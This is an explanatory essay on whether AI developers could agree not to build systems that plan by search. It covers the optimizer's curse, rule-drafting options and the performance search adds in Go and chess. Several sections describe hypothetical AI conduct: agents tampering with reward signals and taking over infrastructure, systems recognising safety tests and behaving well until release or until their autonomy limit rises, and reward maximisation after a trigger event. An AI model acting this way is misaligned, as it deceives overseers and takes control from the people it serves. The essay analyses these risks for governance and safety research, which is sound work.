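# Coordinating AI developers not to build systems that plan by search

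## What planning by search is, and the case for leaving it unbuilt

A computer system that plans by search generates candidate plans, scores each one by its expected results, and carries out a plan that scores highly. Route finders and chess programs have worked like this for decades, and developers now add similar search procedures to language models, the systems behind chatbots. Psychologists also use search to model human planning, and *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, 2026) describes search through a tree of possible decisions as the main computational framework for doing so.

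Some AI researchers think developers should not build the most capable systems of this kind. *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), a paper in *Science* whose co-authors include the senior researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, makes this proposal for long-term planning agents (LTPAs). These are algorithms designed to produce plans and to prefer those that better serve a goal over a long horizon. Governments would forbid developers to build sufficiently capable LTPAs and would tightly control the resources needed to build them. Such a ban would need the consent of companies, and probably of several states, each of which would want to know that the others were complying.

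### Candidates, a grader and a horizon

A delivery van has three parcels for addresses on one long road. Address A is 4 minutes east of the depot, C is 14 minutes east, and B is 5 minutes west. A planning program lists the six possible orders, which are its candidate plans, and uses a map to add up the driving times for each. The function, model or person that scores candidate plans is called the grader, and here it is the function that adds up the times. The program then chooses the fastest order, B, A, C, which takes 24 minutes. The slowest would have taken 42.

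The horizon is how far ahead, in time or steps, a system weighs the results of its actions. A program that looked only one stop ahead would always pick the nearest remaining address. It would send the van to A, then B, then C, and the round would take 32 minutes. Looking to the end of the round saves eight minutes, though the first leg is slightly longer. But long horizons require a lot of computation. With b possible actions at each step and h steps, there are b^h plans, so ten actions and forty steps give 10^40, far too many to score one by one. Practical systems consider only a small fraction of the possible plans.

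Best-of-N sampling is the simplest way to plan by search. A trained model produces N answers or plans for the same request, which differ because the model picks its words partly at random. A grader scores all N, and the system returns the top one. The grader may be a second trained model, or a program that runs a set of checks on proposed software. The computation needed to generate the answers rises in proportion to N. The horizon depends entirely on the grader. It is a day or two if the grader scores an email by whether the recipient will reply, and ten years if it scores a business plan by profits in ten years.

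Monte Carlo tree search builds a plan one step at a time, using a tree whose root is the present situation and whose branches are possible actions. The program starts at the root and moves down the tree, at each fork taking the action with the largest value of Q + c√(ln V / n). Q is the average result found so far beneath that action, n is the number of times the program has tried the action, V is the number of visits to the fork, and c is a constant. The second term is large for actions the program has rarely tried, so it keeps returning to them. At the edge of the tree, the program adds a new position and estimates its value, either by taking random actions to the end or by using a trained network. It then updates the averages on every branch it passed through. After thousands of rounds, it takes the action it has visited most. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee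 Sedol in 2016, combined a variant of this search with trained networks that suggested moves and scored positions.

### Where the search sits

In AlphaGo, the search is a program outside the neural networks that calls them as it runs. This is explicit search, and best-of-N sampling is another example. An engineer can find the search loop in the source code, count the candidates and switch the loop off. Explicit search also uses inference-time compute, which is the computation used to run a trained model.

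With the tree search switched off, AlphaGo's move network still proposes a move in a single pass. It is harder to say whether such a network plans. Training adjusts millions of numerical weights to improve the network's outputs. If weighing future consequences improves them, training may produce a network that does this weighing inside its own computations, which is called learned planning. Learned planning doesn't appear in the source code, and the developer may not know it is there. Search is also hard to define, because one can describe any computation as a search by inventing an objective that gives one point to the output it actually produces and zero to everything else. A rule that relied on the word "search" alone would therefore cover either every computation or whichever ones its enforcers chose.

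Developers can also use search to produce training data. In distillation of search, a developer runs a compute-intensive search many times, records the choices, and trains a network to reproduce them without searching. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 successor to AlphaGo, did this in a loop. Tree search improved on the network's moves, the network trained on the improved moves, and the stronger network guided the next round of search. The finished network keeps part of the benefit when no search is running, so a ban on running search would not cover using the network that way.

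Reasoning models, which are language models trained by reinforcement learning to write out their reasoning at length before they answer, straddle these categories. That reasoning may list and compare several plans in plain words, although no outside program runs a search.

### Picking the top score selects for errors

Suppose the van's map has a misprint. It gives 1 minute for the drive between B and C, which really takes 19.

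| Order of stops | Actual minutes | Minutes according to the faulty map |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 32 | 14 |
| A, C, B | 33 | 15 |
| B, A, C | 24 | 24 |
| B, C, A | 34 | 16 |
| C, A, B | 33 | 33 |
| C, B, A | 42 | 24 |

The program now chooses A, B, C, with a predicted time of 14 minutes, but the van takes 32. The misprint would not have slowed a driver who picked an order at random. It slows the program by eight minutes because the program picks the order with the shortest predicted time, and the misprint makes A, B, C look shortest.

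Decision analysts call the general effect the optimizer's curse. Suppose N plans are equally good, and the grader scores each at its true worth plus normally distributed noise with mean zero and standard deviation s. The plan with the largest upward error then gets the top score. On average, that score exceeds the plan's true worth by about 1.5s when N is 10, 2.5s when N is 100, and 3.2s when N is 1,000.

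Overrating of that kind does little damage by itself. If all the plans are equally good, the forecast is too high but the choice does no harm. Search still helps when the plans differ. If their true worth also varies with standard deviation s, the best-scoring of 1,000 plans scores about 4.6s above the average plan, and half of that lead is real. With normally distributed noise, the error also grows very slowly as plans are added, reaching only about 13s with 10^40 equally good plans.

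The case against search depends on a different kind of error. Suppose one plan in a thousand is disastrous but, through a flaw in the grader, scores higher than any sound plan. A system that picks the highest-scoring of 10 plans will choose a disastrous one about 1% of the time. With 1,000 plans the figure is 63%, and with 10,000 it is nearly 100%. A stronger search thus turns a rare failure into the usual outcome. The standard statistical remedy is to mark down very high scores based on prior expectations, but that works only where the expectations are sound, and a wide enough search will reach plans for which they are not.

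How common such plans are is an empirical question. Van routing has few of them. There is much more room for them when a plan's results run through people, markets and other computers, and when the grader is a trained model or a hurried human reviewer. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) adds that the main system is more likely to exploit a helper model when it trains directly on the helper's output, and that the likelihood also depends on the main system's ability and the computation available for finding an exploit. The number and source of the candidate plans matter too. Ten plans drawn from a model that imitates sensible people test a grader much less severely than ten billion drawn from everything a machine could do.

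### Planners that maximise reward

A second argument concerns systems whose rewards come from people. In reinforcement learning (RL), a system receives numerical rewards and learns to act in ways that get more of them. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) describes an ambiguity in any such reward. Suppose an operator sends a large reward whenever a room is clean. The agent could hypothesize that it is rewarded for clean rooms, or that it is rewarded whenever the signal arrives, whatever the state of the room. The two have always occurred together, so the agent's past observations fit both hypotheses. The agent can test which is right by interfering with the signal and seeing what happens.

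Michael Cohen, the lead author, went through the assumptions in a podcast interview with the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group. The argument assumes that the agent forms hypotheses about the world at least as well as people do, and gathers information when the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. The agent does not rule out in advance that tampering with the reward signal brings high reward, and testing this has no extreme drawbacks. There must also be some course of action that the agent can expect to give it control of human infrastructure. If these assumptions hold, a planner that scores plans by long-run reward will give the takeover plan a high score. After a takeover, only an interruption can lower the reward, and spending more energy on security always makes an interruption a little less likely without ever reducing the probability to zero.

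People may well interrupt the agent, and they also use energy. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* says that the agent would outcompete humans for energy and leave none for growing food. In the *Science* article, Cohen and colleagues extend the argument from RL agents to LTPAs generally, arguing that a planner with almost any long-term goal has an incentive to deceive people who might obstruct it.

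Much of this case depends on how far ahead the agent plans. *Asymptotically unambitious artificial general intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2020) had already set out the takeover problem, and Cohen has described a design that avoids it by shortening the horizon. The agent talks with an operator in a sealed room and counts only the reward of the current episode. To leave, the operator presses a button that ends the episode before the door opens, so nothing the agent causes outside can increase its reward. The same property makes long-horizon planning both dangerous and commercially valuable. Cohen concedes that the sealed-room agent would be awkward to use because it could not deal with the economy at high speed.

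*Existential risks from AI?* (2024), an essay from the standpoint of psychology, objects that the *Science* article misdescribes reinforcement learning. It argues that reward only makes the preceding response more probable, so an animal or a machine can learn this way without valuing reward, and an engineer would have to add the desire for reward deliberately. The objection has force against the claim that every system trained by reinforcement learning will pursue its reward signal, but little against a system that predicts the reward each plan will bring and takes the plan with the highest prediction, because its procedure is to pursue reward. *Michael Cohen*, a profile published by the AI safety nonprofit LawZero, accordingly states the finding for "advanced algorithms that explicitly plan over the long term". The *Science* article's argument therefore gives better grounds for restricting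 planners than for restricting reinforcement learning in general.

In the interview with the Center for AI Policy, Cohen said that benign LTPAs, even magnificent ones, exist in theory, but that nobody has a solid understanding of how to make them. He would relax the ban as the science improved.

### Why passing a test proves little

Cohen and colleagues think that testing, the usual way regulators deal with a doubtful product, is unlikely to work for capable planners. If a tester gives a system a real chance to escape human control, it may succeed. The tester can instead stage a false chance in a closed environment, but a system that recognises the staging has every reason to behave well until its release. *Position* (2025), a paper on regulating AI agents by the sequences of actions they take without supervision, restates the dilemma and compares this behaviour to that of people in job interviews.

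The more often dangerous systems recognise a test, the less a pass tells us about safety. Suppose, for illustration, that one system in five is dangerous, that safe systems always pass, and that a dangerous system passes only when it recognises the test. If dangerous systems recognise the test one time in ten, a pass lowers the probability of danger from 20% to about 2%. If they recognise it nine times in ten, a pass lowers the probability only to about 18%. Repeating the test adds little if the same clues reveal it each time. Cohen worries that recognition could go from rare to common without warning. He says hundreds of papers over several years might show that a method of tricking agents works on the best systems of the day, and all of them would be irrelevant to the first system that recognised the trick.

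Tests are still useful, because a failure can show that a system is unsafe. In February 2026 The Star's *AI triggering 'flashing warning signals', researcher says* reported a speech in Paris in which Russell said that the behaviour of AI systems in tests should already be moving policymakers to act. Noema's *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition* reports his stronger view that reasoning models have crossed a long-feared threshold, beyond which a system is capable enough to achieve its objectives whatever they are. If he is right, the *Science* article's argument applies to systems that companies already sell. Even if he is wrong about the date, passing a test does not show that a capable planner is safe.

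### Is planning itself the problem?

In 2022 researchers in AI alignment, the effort to give AI systems goals that their makers would endorse, publicly debated whether the danger lies in planning itself. The essay that began the exchange criticized two designs. In one, a system's sole aim is to find the plan that a grader scores highest. In the other, a system considers all possible plans and picks the one that scores highest on a fixed function. The essay compared two schoolchildren, one who cares about working hard and one who cares about his mother believing that he works hard. At first they behave alike. As the second child gets cleverer, he finds ways to earn her approval without the work, and in the extreme case he looks only for those. The essay advised giving up both designs because probably no one would ever build a grader that could withstand a system searching for such shortcuts.

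One respondent took this as advice not to build AI systems that search for high-scoring plans, and asked when such advice would be good enough. Planning looks like a useful ingredient of powerful AI, and researchers have no safe algorithm to replace it. The only candidate close to working is much the same kind of planning, aimed at a goal that gives the system no reason to disempower people. The respondent said that not building these systems might still be acceptable if planning turned out not to be an effective ingredient, or if one could persuade people to refrain because of the danger. In the second case, the same problem must also not return through systems that learn to plan internally.

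The author answered that people cannot avoid planning and do not need to, but that the problem lay in particular designs. These require the builder to make a grader that no possible plan can fool, and the number of possible plans grows exponentially with how far ahead the system plans. Someone who thinks of three ways to spend an afternoon and picks the most appealing one has used a grader, but has not searched for whatever would produce the strongest possible feeling of appeal. A sensible planner would also avoid thoughts likely to corrupt its own judgement. The author admitted not knowing how to get the benefits of search without the risks, and agreed that a capable system with bad values would still be lethal.

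Another participant thought the contrast too favourable to the second kind of system, because someone who instils a value directly can also get it slightly wrong. A trainer who wants diamonds may mistakenly reward a plan that yields pictures of diamonds, and a capable system will then use all its abilities to pursue pictures. Nobody in the exchange could show whether a flawed grader or a flawed value would be the smaller error in practice. Participants also disagreed about whether a developer who gave up maximising search would lose to one who kept it, which affects the incentive to cheat.

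If the author is right, a ban need not cover all planning. It could forbid systems that search a vast range of plans for the one a grader scores highest, and permit those that weigh a few sensible options. But such a ban would need a way to tell the two apart, and no one in the exchange offered one. That leaves the respondent's two conditions. The first already looks doubtful, since Go programs play far better with tree search than without it. The following sections examine the second, which is whether companies and states could agree to leave capable long-horizon planners unbuilt and keep to the agreement, given that training may produce planning that nobody programmed.

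## Writing the rule: what counts as search-based planning

An agreement not to build certain systems must be written so that an engineer can tell, before starting a project, whether it is legal. Drafters can define the forbidden systems by their algorithm, purpose, training, behavior, abilities or the computation they use. These definitions overlap much less than one might expect.

Six systems help to compare possible rules. Two are a van's route planner and a chess engine. The other four use the same large language model. They are a chatbot that produces a single answer, a program that samples 1,000 of the chatbot's answers and returns the highest-scoring one, a reasoning model, and a coding agent that writes and runs software for 24 hours without help. Any sensible rule would allow the route planner, the chess engine and the single-answer chatbot. The other three are harder to classify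 because how closely they resemble the planners that worry Cohen and colleagues depends on what they score and how far ahead they look.

### Naming the algorithm

The most literal rule would ban running tree search, best-of-N sampling or any other program that generates plans, scores them and selects one by its score. An inspector with the source code could check compliance. But the rule would also ban route planners, chess engines and the software that schedules trains and hospital shifts. It would not cover a reasoning model that compares plans in its written reasoning, or a network trained by distillation to reproduce the results of search without running it. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) notes that AlphaGo Zero's final network, without search, played at roughly the level of a human professional.

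The rule could also treat similar products differently. *LocalLSTC* (2026) describes an agent that operates a computer through its screen and plans each step from a stored record of its goal and progress. The paper contrasts this design with agents that sample several candidates and have a separate judge rank them. The rule would ban the agents with a judge and permit LocalLSTC, though a customer might use either for the same job.

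The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the EU's AI Act counted software as AI if its developers had used a technique listed in an annex. The annex listed machine learning, logic- and knowledge-based approaches, and a third group that included "search and optimization methods". *An Assessment of the AI Regulation Proposed by the European Commission* (2021) objected that this covered any software that uses statistics or search. Other critics feared the list would be too narrow. *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (2026) cites one who warned that it might exclude future techniques and another who doubted that anyone could update it fast enough. The proposal did empower the Commission to amend the list, as *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024) explains.

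The Act the EU adopted in 2024 has no such annex. Its definition requires that a system infer how to produce its outputs, and an explanatory recital gives machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches as ways of doing so. Search and optimization are no longer listed. The definition is still broad, and *AI Act for the Working Programmer* (2024) points out that one could argue every program ever written infers from a symbolic representation of its task. UNESCO's description of AI methods still includes planning, scheduling and search, according to *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026).

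The EU can use a broad definition because many of the Act's duties also depend on other factors, such as the system's purpose. A ban would cover every system that meets its definition unless its drafters added another test.

### Purpose and training

Cohen and colleagues define LTPAs by purpose. The wording Cohen gave the Center for AI Policy requires an LTPA to be "designed" to make plans and to rank them by how well it expects each to serve a goal over a "long time horizon". Cohen's central example is a reinforcement learning agent with a long horizon. The wording also covers algorithms not yet invented, much as the Biological Weapons Convention bans germs and toxins by purpose instead of listing species.

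Much depends on the words "designed" and "long". A company can say that it designed a helpful assistant and that any planning is a by-product of training. "Long" depends on the unit of measurement. *Agent Design Space*, a section of an AI textbook, measures the planning horizon in stages, which are the points in time an agent considers. A doctor who may order a test before treating a patient plans over two stages. A stage can last a second or a season, so a chess engine that looks 40 moves ahead has a horizon that is long in stages but short in hours. Calendar time is the better measure here because the takeover argument concerns effects in the outside world. Even then, a forestry program that schedules felling over 80 years meets the definition, so Cohen's proposal adds a test of capability.

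A rule about training would avoid arguments over intent. It could forbid reinforcement learning on rewards that depend on what happens more than a day after the action. An auditor could check the reward code and the training logs, and the rule would apply directly to Cohen's central example. But it would also ban a greenhouse heating controller that is rewarded for the size of the harvest. A larger fault is that the rule wouldn't cover what developers do after training. A developer could sample 1,000 business plans from an ordinary chatbot and use a grader to score them by their predicted profits in ten years, without any further training.

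### Counting computation

The EU's AI Act already counts the operations used in training. It presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and its provider then has extra duties, such as supplying technical documentation. A common estimate of training computation is 6ND, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable weights) and D is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training data. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (Osogami, 2025) applies this estimate to Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, and gets about 4 × 10^25 operations.

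Suppose the four language-model systems all use a model of this size. A training threshold of 10^25 operations would cover all four, while one of 10^26, the figure in an American executive order that President Trump later revoked, would cover none. No training threshold can separate the chatbot that gives one answer from the program that picks the best of 1,000, because both use the same model.

Run-time computation can make up for a smaller training run. Forethought suggests, as a rule of thumb, that a tenfold increase in run-time computation has about the same effect as a fivefold increase in training computation. By that rule, a model trained with 10^24 operations might perform like one trained with about 6 × 10^26 if its user multiplied the run-time computation by 10,000. Many current techniques stop helping before that point, though developers are quickly finding better ones.

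Drafters could cap run-time computation instead. Producing a token takes roughly two operations per parameter, so a 1,000-token answer from this model takes about 8 × 10^14 operations, and 1,000 such answers take 8 × 10^17. A reasoning model that writes 20,000 tokens uses about 1.6 × 10^16. The coding agent, at 50 tokens a second for 24 hours, uses about 3.5 × 10^18. A cap of 10^17 per request would forbid the best-of-1,000 program and the coding agent and allow the other four systems.

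Osogami argues that such a cap would not be enough for advanced agents, because researchers know much less about how ability grows with run-time computation than about how it grows with training. They have studied only a few strategies, and the results depend heavily on the task and the model.

Several parties can also run the same agent in parallel, perhaps without knowing of one another. Even if every run is under the cap, a catastrophic loophole that any single run would probably miss is then likely to turn up in one of them. The effect is the same as when one program scores more plans.

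It is also unclear what counts as a single run, because one agent can store its results and a different agent can retrieve them later and continue the work.

Finally, running and training are hard to separate in agents that keep learning. An agent can distil the results of its tree search into its own language model as it works, and then reproduce them with very little computation.

### Counting actions

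Osogami instead proposes limiting how many actions an agent takes on its own. If experience shows that all sequences of up to T − 1 unsupervised actions carry a very low risk of catastrophe, the regulator permits sequences of T actions. One more action should not change the risk much, so it is still low. Once experience with T actions shows that their risk is also very low, the limit rises to T + 1. Osogami compares this with training thresholds, where a good record for models trained with 10^24 operations justifies accepting models trained with 10^25.

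A developer or deployer would submit three filings. The first would describe the action space, meaning everything the agent may do on its own. The second would state the autonomy limit, which is the longest sequence of actions allowed before a person must intervene, and explain how to count those actions. The third would give the safety evidence for shorter sequences, such as operating records and test results. The regulator would then decide whether the developer could deploy the agent. Limits would differ between types of agent, such as those that control machinery and those that write text. An agent that reached its limit would consult a person or shut down. The agent would keep the count itself, and the law would penalise developers who cheated.

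Every action in the space must be harmless in normal circumstances, so the space can never include launching a nuclear weapon. The limit is meant to prevent sequences of individually harmless actions that together cause harm. Osogami judges sequences without considering the state of the world in which they begin, because nobody can fully observe that state or say which of its features might lead to a catastrophe.

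It is not obvious what to count. Osogami suggests counting actions with outside effects, such as calls to other software, but not individual words or steps of reasoning. But LocalLSTC can act by running a script, and one script can contain a thousand commands. Osogami would count the actions of cooperating agents together as a graph, but has no solution for agents whose actions combine by chance. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (Boddy and Joseph, 2025) proposes measuring and limiting agency directly, as a property separate from intelligence. Counting actions is a cruder way to do something similar.

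Gathering enough evidence to raise the limit safely is a bigger difficulty. An agent with 20 possible actions at each step has about ten trillion possible sequences of ten actions, so experience can cover only those it tends to choose. To be 95% sure that fewer than one in a million of these ends badly, a regulator needs about three million sequences without a failure. If collecting them took a month each time, raising the limit from 10 actions to 1,000, one action at a time, would take 82 years. Osogami wants the rule to slow developers down, and a regulator could raise the limit in larger steps. But even a perfect record proves little if the agent is waiting for a chance to misbehave. Osogami notes that an agent could behave well until a set date. It could also behave well until its limit was high enough for a takeover.

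The rule puts no limit on search itself. A system could compare a billion plans before taking its first action.

### Measuring ability

A capability rule would forbid systems that can do certain things, however they do them. One common measure of capability is the length of the tasks a system can complete, counted as the time a skilled person would need. A treaty might set the line at systems that complete half of all day-long tasks. This measure tracks the danger more closely than a count of operations does, but it is taken after the developer has built the system. A system that recognises the test may also fail on purpose, and a developer can lower the score by leaving out useful tools.

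A system's planning horizon is also different from the length of the tasks it can complete. A coding agent may finish a day's work by fixing one error after another, without comparing plans. Chess engines compare millions of lines of play but cannot complete an hour-long office task.

More than 1,000 experts and public figures have signed a call for a ban based on what an AI system can do. They want nobody to develop superintelligent AI until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe and controllable, and strong public support, according to The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*. Russell, who signed the call and co-authored the LTPA proposal, wrote that this was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a proposal to require adequate safety, CBS News reports. The aim is clear enough, but an inspector would still need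 a way to measure superintelligence.

### The six systems compared

The table applies one version of each rule to the six systems. "Long" means a day or more. The cap on actions is 1,000, which the coding agent exceeds if it issues one command a minute.

| Rule forbids | Route planner | Chess engine | Chatbot, one answer | Chatbot, best of 1,000 | Reasoning model | Day-long coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
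| Programs that score and select plans | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed | Depends on whether it ranks candidates |
| Algorithms designed to plan over a long horizon | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Depends on the grader | Disputed | Disputed |
| Reinforcement learning on long-delayed rewards | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Depends on its training tasks |
| Training above 10^25 operations | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
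| More than 10^17 operations per request | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden |
| More than 1,000 actions without a person | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Completing half of day-long tasks | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Depends on its tools | Depends on its tools | Forbidden if it succeeds often enough |

In the best-of-1,000 column, a ban on search algorithms forbids the program even if the grader only checks spelling, while a cap on actions allows it even if the grader scores plans for controlling an industry in ten years' time. Only the rule about purpose depends on what the grader scores, but it also has the most disputed cells. A workable ban would therefore have to combine purpose with something easier to measure.

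### Cohen and colleagues' combined rule

Cohen and colleagues propose a rule that applies only to long-term planning agents (LTPAs). Regulators list dangerous capabilities, meaning those that would let a system escape human control and take over infrastructure, and estimate the resources and kind of training needed to produce such a system. An LTPA counts as dangerously capable if its developer used enough resources for it to "potentially exhibit" those capabilities, and nobody may build one. The regulator does not have to demonstrate the capabilities in a test, which matters because Cohen and colleagues expect dangerous systems to pass safety tests. The proposal also includes mandatory reporting and controls on production.

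In the interview, Cohen applied the rule to running systems as well as training them. If an algorithm produces arbitrarily competent plans, the rule would forbid running it with so much computation that nobody could rule out an escape. A chatbot with a ten-year grader would fall under this part of the rule if it ran with enough computation.

The capability threshold is the least developed part. Osogami points out that the *Science* article does not specify how much computation is enough. Cohen suggested in the interview that the threshold might be ten to a power in the twenties, or perhaps in the thirties. Even 10^30 is 25,000 times the estimate for Llama 3.1 405B, so the choice of number decides whether the rule covers ordinary chatbots or nothing at all. *Governance frameworks should address the prospect of AI systems* (2024), the press release for the article, says that the authors did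 not consider the systems of the time existentially dangerous and found it very hard to predict when later ones might be. Cohen expects the rule to ban some harmless systems too, but thinks it would be too risky for regulators to wait for a tighter boundary.

Cohen would exempt systems that purely imitate people. Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people would accept human extinction if they had such control. A system that gained total control and accepted human extinction would therefore be a very poor imitation of a person.

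*Imitation learning considered unsafe?* objects that people plan, so a system that learns to reproduce their decisions should end up with something like their planning process. Cohen and Hutter answer a related worry, that a planner inside the imitator might seize power to improve its predictions. Such a planner would only have seen its choices affect the computation it is part of. It would have no reason to act on the theory that they also affect the outside world, because that theory is more complicated and no evidence supports it. This argument applies to a planner that aims to predict accurately. The simpler answer for a copy of human planning is that it would plan about as well as a human does, which the exemption is meant to allow.

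The exemption gives developers little of what they want from search. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) says there is no reason to expect pure imitation to make a model more capable than the people it imitates. Cohen adds that an imitator may need to be more capable internally than its outputs show, and that retraining it towards another goal might bring out that extra capability. The exemption should therefore lapse when a developer retrains the imitator or adds a grader to score its answers.

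Today's chatbots would not qualify for the exemption. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) describes all leading language models as reinforcement learning agents that a penalty keeps close to an imitative base model. Companies would probably ask for the exemption to cover models that stay close enough to their base model. The penalty uses the KL divergence, which measures how much evidence an observer would expect to gather that the actions were chosen by the new model rather than the base model.

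The paper proves that closeness of this kind can permit very bad behaviour. An ideal imitator considers every computable hypothesis about how people act and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. Each hypothesis that fits the data has a variant that behaves identically until some unprecedented event, and then maximises reward. If the variant's program is 20 bits longer, it gets about a millionth of the original's weight. More data will not reduce that share until the event occurs, because the two hypotheses make the same predictions up to then. A reinforcement learning agent can therefore start maximising reward once the event occurs, with a total divergence of only about 20 bits, even if the people in the training data would never have done so.

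Real language models are not ideal imitators, so the researchers also trained an agent with a penalty for departing from Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model. The agent exploited the model's tendency not to rule out simple behaviours, and the paper calls the result "not catastrophic, but it is bad". An exemption for near-imitation would therefore need something better than a limit on divergence. The paper suggests an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain, but nobody can yet compute one in practice.

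### A draft clause

A clause that combines purpose, horizon and computation might read:

> No party shall build or run a general-purpose AI system that selects plans by their expected results more than 30 days ahead, if training the system and producing its training data took more than 10^24 operations. This applies whether the selection happens in a separate program, the model's written reasoning or the trained network. A model that learned from the choices of a forbidden system is also forbidden.

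The threshold is a tenth of the EU's because every system the clause covers can gain from search. Adding run-time computation to the total would achieve little, because the 1,000 answers take only 8 × 10^17 operations, less than a ten-millionth of 10^25, yet may greatly change what a system can do. The sentence on learning from a forbidden system covers distillation.

The rule would have three exemptions. The first covers programs confined to a listed task, such as routing, timetabling, forestry or board games. The second covers pure imitators of people, subject to the condition above about retraining and graders. The third covers advice that a person reads and decides on before anyone acts, so a reasoning model could still compare pension plans. This last exemption weakens the rule, since a busy manager may approve plans unread. The parties would also review the clause regularly, because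 Cohen wants the ban to loosen as the science improves.

The route planner, the chess engine and the single-answer chatbot stay legal. The best-of-1,000 program becomes illegal only if its grader evaluates outcomes more than 30 days ahead and the system acts on the result without review. The coding agent is legal as long as it plans only to the end of its day's work, but an agent that runs a company for a year is illegal.

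The 30-day limit is the weakest part of the rule. A grader can take account of the distant future without appearing to. A chess engine that searches ten moves ahead scores the position it reaches by how promising it is, so the score reflects the rest of the game. Similarly, a planner told to raise a company's share price by next Friday is well within the limit, although the price depends on what investors expect over decades. Inspectors might notice this if they could read the grader, but with learned planning there may be no grader to read. A developer could reward a model only for work finished within a day, and honestly declare a one-day horizon, even though the network had learned to weigh results years away.

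## Estimating what a developer gives up by not using search

The more valuable search is to a developer, the more the developer gains by breaking a promise not to use it. Parties to an agreement therefore need some estimate of that value before they sign. Board games give the cleanest measurements, because researchers can run the same trained network with and without search and compare how often it wins.

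### Go and chess

Game programs have Elo ratings, as human chess players do. A player rated d points above an opponent should score an average of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) per game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5. A 200-point lead gives an average score of about 0.76, and a 400-point lead gives about 0.91.

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) reports a rating of 5,185 for AlphaGo Zero using tree search with five seconds per move. The same network without search, playing the move to which it gave the highest probability, was rated 3,055. Taken literally, the 2,130-point gap means the network alone would win about one game in 211,000 against the full program. It was still almost as strong as the first version of AlphaGo, rated 3,144, which beat the European champion in 2015 using search on 176 graphics chips. Training on the results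 of search had made the network roughly that strong in a single pass.

The gaps in chess are smaller but still large. The AlphaZero and Leela ratings in the table share a scale because those programs played in the same tournament. The other two rows each have their own scale.

| Network | Rating without search | Rating with search | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (Go) | 3,055 | 5,185 | 2,130 |
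| AlphaZero (chess), 400 simulations per move | 1,777 | 2,470 | 693 |
| Leela Chess Zero, 400 simulations per move | 2,292 | 2,858 | 566 |
| Braun's chess network, 100,000 simulations per move | 1,658 | 3,251 | 1,593 |

The AlphaZero and Leela figures come from *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024). The last row comes from *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026), which also reports results for smaller amounts of search. The rating rose to 2,456 with 100 simulations per move, 2,925 with 1,000 and 3,114 with 10,000. Half of the total gain came from the first 100 simulations and four-fifths from the first 1,000.

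A chess developer would therefore give up much less under a cap on search than under a ban. But a cap might not remove much of the danger. In the earlier example of a flawed grader, going from 100 plans to 1,000 raises the chance of a disastrous choice from about 10% to 63%. The comparison is loose because simulations in a tree are not independent plans, but it suggests that the amount of search that provides most of the benefit may also bring much of the risk.

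### Chess networks that play without search

Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested how well a network could play chess without looking ahead. They took 10 million games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine, estimate the chance of winning after each legal move. The resulting 15.3 billion estimates would have taken a single copy of Stockfish about 24 years. They then trained a network of 270 million parameters to predict the estimates. In fast games on Lichess, it reached a rating of 2,895 against humans but only 2,299 against other programs.

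The network learned from an engine that searches, so the result does not show that search was unnecessary. The network also finished about 400 points below that engine in a tournament. It did some search itself, since it scored every legal move, typically about 30, and played the best. "Without search" meant that it did not examine the replies. In overwhelmingly winning positions, it sometimes switched between several ways of winning without completing any of them, so the researchers let Stockfish choose the move when the network gave each of its top five moves a winning chance above 99%.

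Newer networks play better and use much less computation. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports a rating of 2,374 for a network that picks its move in one pass, compared with 2,299 for DeepMind's on the same scale. It uses about one fifty-sixth of the computation per move. But it too learned from games that an engine played with search, and when the team put it inside Leela Chess Zero, which also searches, that engine became more than 100 points stronger.

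Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, improved a released network of this kind by having it play itself without any search. Its accuracy on a set of 100,000 puzzles rose from 93.9% to 94.9%, while its playing strength stayed level or rose slightly. They avoid calling such networks grandmasters because nobody has tested them in slow games and because online ratings tend to be high.

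All these networks are strong partly because their training used search. They help to estimate what a developer would give up under a ban on running search, but not under the draft clause's further ban on models that learn from a forbidden system. Estimating that loss would require a network with no search anywhere in its training history.

Search adds almost nothing on some tasks, even within chess. Monroe and colleagues compare programs that predict which move a human will play. An earlier program, Allie, was right 55.7% of the time without search and 55.9% with it. Their own program, Maia-3, is right 57.1% of the time without search and has less than a quarter as many parameters as Allie.

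### Imitating human work

A developer who gives up search could still sell a system that imitates people, trained on records of human work to produce what a person would probably have produced next. Such a system suits jobs that call for ordinary competent work and have plenty of examples to learn from, such as routine letters or translation. Copies can also work together. In the Center for AI Policy interview, Cohen said that imitators supervising other imitators would amount to an organisation of humans, and he thought developers should build such systems.

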